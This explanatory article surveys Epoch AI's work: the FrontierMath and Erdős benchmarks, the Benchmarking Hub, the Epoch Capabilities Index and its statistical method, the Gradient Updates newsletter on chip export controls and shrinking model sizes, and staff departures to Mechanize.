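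The hardest tier is now saturated too, less than two years after no model could solve more than 2% of the original benchmark. Yang-Hui He goes too far in concluding that AI can solve a generic, well-defined research problem about 90% of the time. A model that gives the right seventy-digit number has almost certainly interpreted the problem correctly and made no serious mistake in a long calculation, which is impressive, but it has not necessarily proved anything. It may have worked out some small cases, found a pattern and extrapolated from it, and a mathematician would call the result a conjecture. In early 2025 users found that o3-mini often failed at school competition problems that required a proof, despite scoring 32% on FrontierMath.

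Some problems also have shortcuts that their authors did not foresee. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. Finding it is a useful research skill, but the problem was meant to test a different one.

Models have since become much better at proofs. In June 2026 the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch basically right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). But even a test of proofs leaves out much of what mathematicians do. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI co-mathematician* that researchers keep revising the question as they search the literature, run calculations and hit dead ends. FrontierMath instead gives models fixed questions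 that are known to have answers.

### Unsolved problems

Epoch has therefore moved on to unsolved problems. Its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* began with a pilot set of 14 in January 2026 and had grown to 50 by the end of July. Professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve each problem. They also rated in advance how important a solution would be, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", so that nobody can play down a result afterwards.

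These problems have no stored answer, so Epoch looks for ones whose solutions a computer can check. One problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, known as the Mathieu group M23. A program can quickly check whether a polynomial has these symmetries, but even a very large search would not find one. The need for a computer check favours concrete problems over ones that call for a new theory. Epoch removed a problem about knots because its program could not reliably identify a correct solution.

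Epoch also changed the terms on which AI companies take part. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work, and Epoch alone owns the benchmark. Any company can buy access to the checking programs, but so far only OpenAI has.

By autumn 2026, mathematicians and AI had solved 10 of the 49 problems then in the set, according to He. Six of the ten were in the lowest category, but one counted as a major advance and one as a breakthrough. AI solved five alone, and people working with AI solved the other five. When a team found the M23 polynomial in August, one member said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the AI contributions. Epoch AI first recorded the problem as solved by humans, and in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for such collaborations.

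Epoch's other new benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), consists of 68 unsolved problems from the hundreds posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked ones he considered both significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the four other models Epoch tested solved none.

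The fall from 98% to 3% is partly due to Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages, but a Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to build up a deep earlier result from scratch. Money seems to matter less, since Epoch's many further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five problems. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and most of the problems remained unsolved.

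In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) noted that even the best AI results had so far applied known techniques. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, which according to He range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. Epoch's lists are far smaller, but they also show how often a model tries an important problem and fails.

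## The Benchmarking Hub and the Gradient Updates newsletter

On 27 November 2024 Epoch launched the AI Benchmarking Hub, a public website for the results of its own tests, which it presented as an independent alternative to the labs' claims (Epoch AI, 2024). Most published scores come from the companies that sell the models, so there is no second test to compare them with. Each company also chooses which benchmarks to report and how many attempts a model gets, so two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. OpenAI's o3, for example, did much worse on FrontierMath in Epoch's test than in OpenAI's own.

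The hub opened with two benchmarks. One, GPQA Diamond, consists of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25% on average. A model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 50% suggests that it knows only a third of the answers. The benchmark measures scientific knowledge and some reasoning, but a model can also find the right answer by ruling out the other three, which researchers can rarely do.

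MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems in MATH, a dataset of school competition problems. The model has to produce the answer itself, so guessing rarely works. The problems test whether it can complete several steps of school mathematics without a mistake. The benchmark had less room to show progress because MATH as a whole was already saturated.

Epoch ran the tests itself, so it could treat every model the same way and publish the data for others to analyse. It also kept a database of models' training compute, so visitors to the hub could plot scores against compute and see whether a better model had simply been trained with more of it. Epoch planned to show models' reasoning on individual questions and to add FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) and SciCodeBench (scientific programming).

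### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones makes new models hard to compare with old ones, because on a test hard enough for the models of 2026, every model of 2022 scores near zero. In late 2025 Epoch introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, allowing comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. By June 2026 it used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

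Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which resembles the statistics used to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

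To find C, D and α, the researchers collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1, and calculates the scores these values predict. It then adjusts all the values together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. This works because the same models were tested on different benchmarks. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on a new benchmark, that benchmark must be hard, and a model that does well on it gets a high C.

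Adding the same number to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version of the fit that gives each model a range of plausible values. This version includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information.

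For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. The formula then gives these expected scores:

| Model | ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 84% | 99% |

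ARC-AGI separates the first two models much better than WeirdML does, but it hardly distinguishes the last two.

Lee reported the scores of 164 and 166, which are from September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a month later Fable 5.1 scored 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. Scores can change like this because Epoch refits the whole scale when new results arrive. Epoch gave the earlier Claude Fable 5 a 90% range of 159 to 166, so a two-point lead means little.

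The long-term trend is clearer. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly twice the length of task that METR found AI could complete. At 14 points a year, that length would double about every 4.3 months, not far from METR's own recent figure of 3.6 months.

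Ho and colleagues also combined the capability scores with training compute to estimate how fast algorithms improve. They assumed C = k × log F + b, where C is the capability score, F is training compute and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Models in the same family, such as Meta's Llama 2, use the same algorithms, so comparing the larger and smaller ones gives k. The average k was 0.168 on the paper's scale, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, a developer would need about a sixth as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same capability. However, k came from just three Llama families, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50x a year.

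### What one number leaves out

GPT-6 Astra led the index in September, but a programmer might have done better with Fable 5.1. Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reported that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering. Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern in earlier Claude models, which did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark involving images.

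*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with four. Models score higher than every human group in the comparison on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. A single score hides this difference, though it still predicts results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions of Ho and colleagues explained about 81% of the variation on average. The single-score index is therefore useful for tracking overall progress, but much less useful for choosing a model for a particular job.

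A point on the index also may not represent the same gain across the scale. *General capability*, a forum essay, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The claim that progress rose from 6 to 14 points a year assumes that a point means the same at 130 as at 160, an assumption that comes from the index's formula rather than from any measurement.

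The index also includes scores reported by developers, which brings back some of the problem the hub was meant to solve. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results, but says its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the bias. In October 2026 Epoch began publishing reviews of benchmarks. Of the eight benchmarks in the reviews it announced on 23 October, it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and the other four did not provide enough information for a verdict.

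High benchmark scores do not yet mean that a model can replace an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Fable 5.1 and Astra did best, with an average of 65%. The article noted that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models' successors, which by then led the index. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

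### Gradient Updates and the chip controls

Epoch's newsletter, Gradient Updates, first appeared on 6 December 2024. A week later, *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) introduced it as a weekly discussion of one question, less formal than a paper but more substantial than a news brief. Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher at Epoch, led the newsletter and wrote most of it. Its articles give their writers' views, not necessarily Epoch's.

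The first issue was about how US export controls on advanced chips had affected Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy AI models. The effects can differ because training a model mostly requires fast arithmetic, while generating text for users depends more on fast memory. The first controls, in October 2022, covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the H800 for China, with the H100's speed at AI arithmetic but slower links. After the US tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia offered the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. The new rules therefore made training much harder but affected deployment less.

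Six weeks after the issue appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scores 140 on the ECI, compared with 143 for OpenAI's o1. Some people took this as proof that the controls had failed. But RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued that DeepSeek had benefited from gaps in them, including the sale of chips that matched US performance and slow updates that gave companies time to stockpile. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on H800s bought before the rules tightened, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. R1 is therefore better evidence about the rules of 2022 than about the stricter ones that followed.

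Chinese models have since stayed a few months behind. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133, which OpenAI had passed three and a half months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scores 157, which OpenAI had passed a little over four months earlier. The real gap may be wider, since many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Epoch has some evidence that developers of such models train more aggressively for benchmarks.

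It is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the controls. In testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Chan blamed both the controls and a shortage of capital for Chinese labs' lack of compute. The shortage of capital is a plausible explanation, since six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Smuggling also makes the effect of the controls harder to judge. Chinese trade data show $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, but Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with smuggling, though not proof of it.

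### The shrinking models of 2024

The second issue, *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), argued that the best models had shrunk since GPT-4. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. Erdil calculated that if this growth had continued, the largest models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion. Erdil instead estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

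OpenAI and Anthropic had not published these numbers, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. A larger model needs more computation and memory for every token, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil compared these figures with a model of how fast and cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it. The comparison suggested that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though Erdil warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of two. Models with published sizes also suggested that newer models could perform better with fewer parameters. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

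Erdil's main explanation was demand. Once millions of people use a model, running it can cost more than training it, so developers can save money by training a smaller model on more text. Training compute can then grow while the model stays the same size. Developers had also learned from the Chinchilla rule that their models were too large for their data, and they could use a large model's output to train a smaller one. Reasoning and producing synthetic data required models to generate more tokens, which made small models even more attractive.

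Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, partly because developers could correct for the Chinchilla rule only once. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

The first prediction looks doubtful, though secrecy about model sizes makes it hard to settle. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $10 per million output tokens, the same price as GPT-4o. By Erdil's reasoning, that suggests a model smaller than GPT-4, although cheaper computing could account for some of the price difference. The second prediction looks more accurate so far. The consultancy Omdia found that the parameter counts of leading models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021 (BizTechReports, *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up*, 2026). DeepSeek's V4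 preview, released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, slightly fewer than Erdil's figure for GPT-4.

### Reach and departures

Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* counted 229,000 website users that year, over three and a half times as many as in 2023, and more than 200 notable mentions in media and reports. The scaling forecast had over 1.5 million views on Twitter, and a report by the US Congressional Budget Office discussed it. These figures measure attention and are weak evidence of whether Epoch's work changed any decisions. Epoch raised $7 million during the year and spent $3 million.

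In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu and Erdil left Epoch to found Mechanize, a start-up whose stated goal was "the full automation of all work". It planned to supply the data, tests and digital environments that developers need to train AI workers. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported on the backlash. *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (Arab Times, 2025) reported that critics also attacked Epoch and that some feared for its reputation as a nonprofit research group. The announcement came three months after Besiroglu apologised for the secrecy about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

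The concern is understandable, because developers can also use automatically scored tests to train their models. People who learned to build such tests at Epoch could use the same skills to speed up automation. Donors worried about AI risk have reason to consider what they are funding, but this does not make Epoch's published measurements less accurate.

Gradient Updates continued under other authors. Epoch published 37 issues in 2025, and the newsletter was still appearing in the autumn of 2026.
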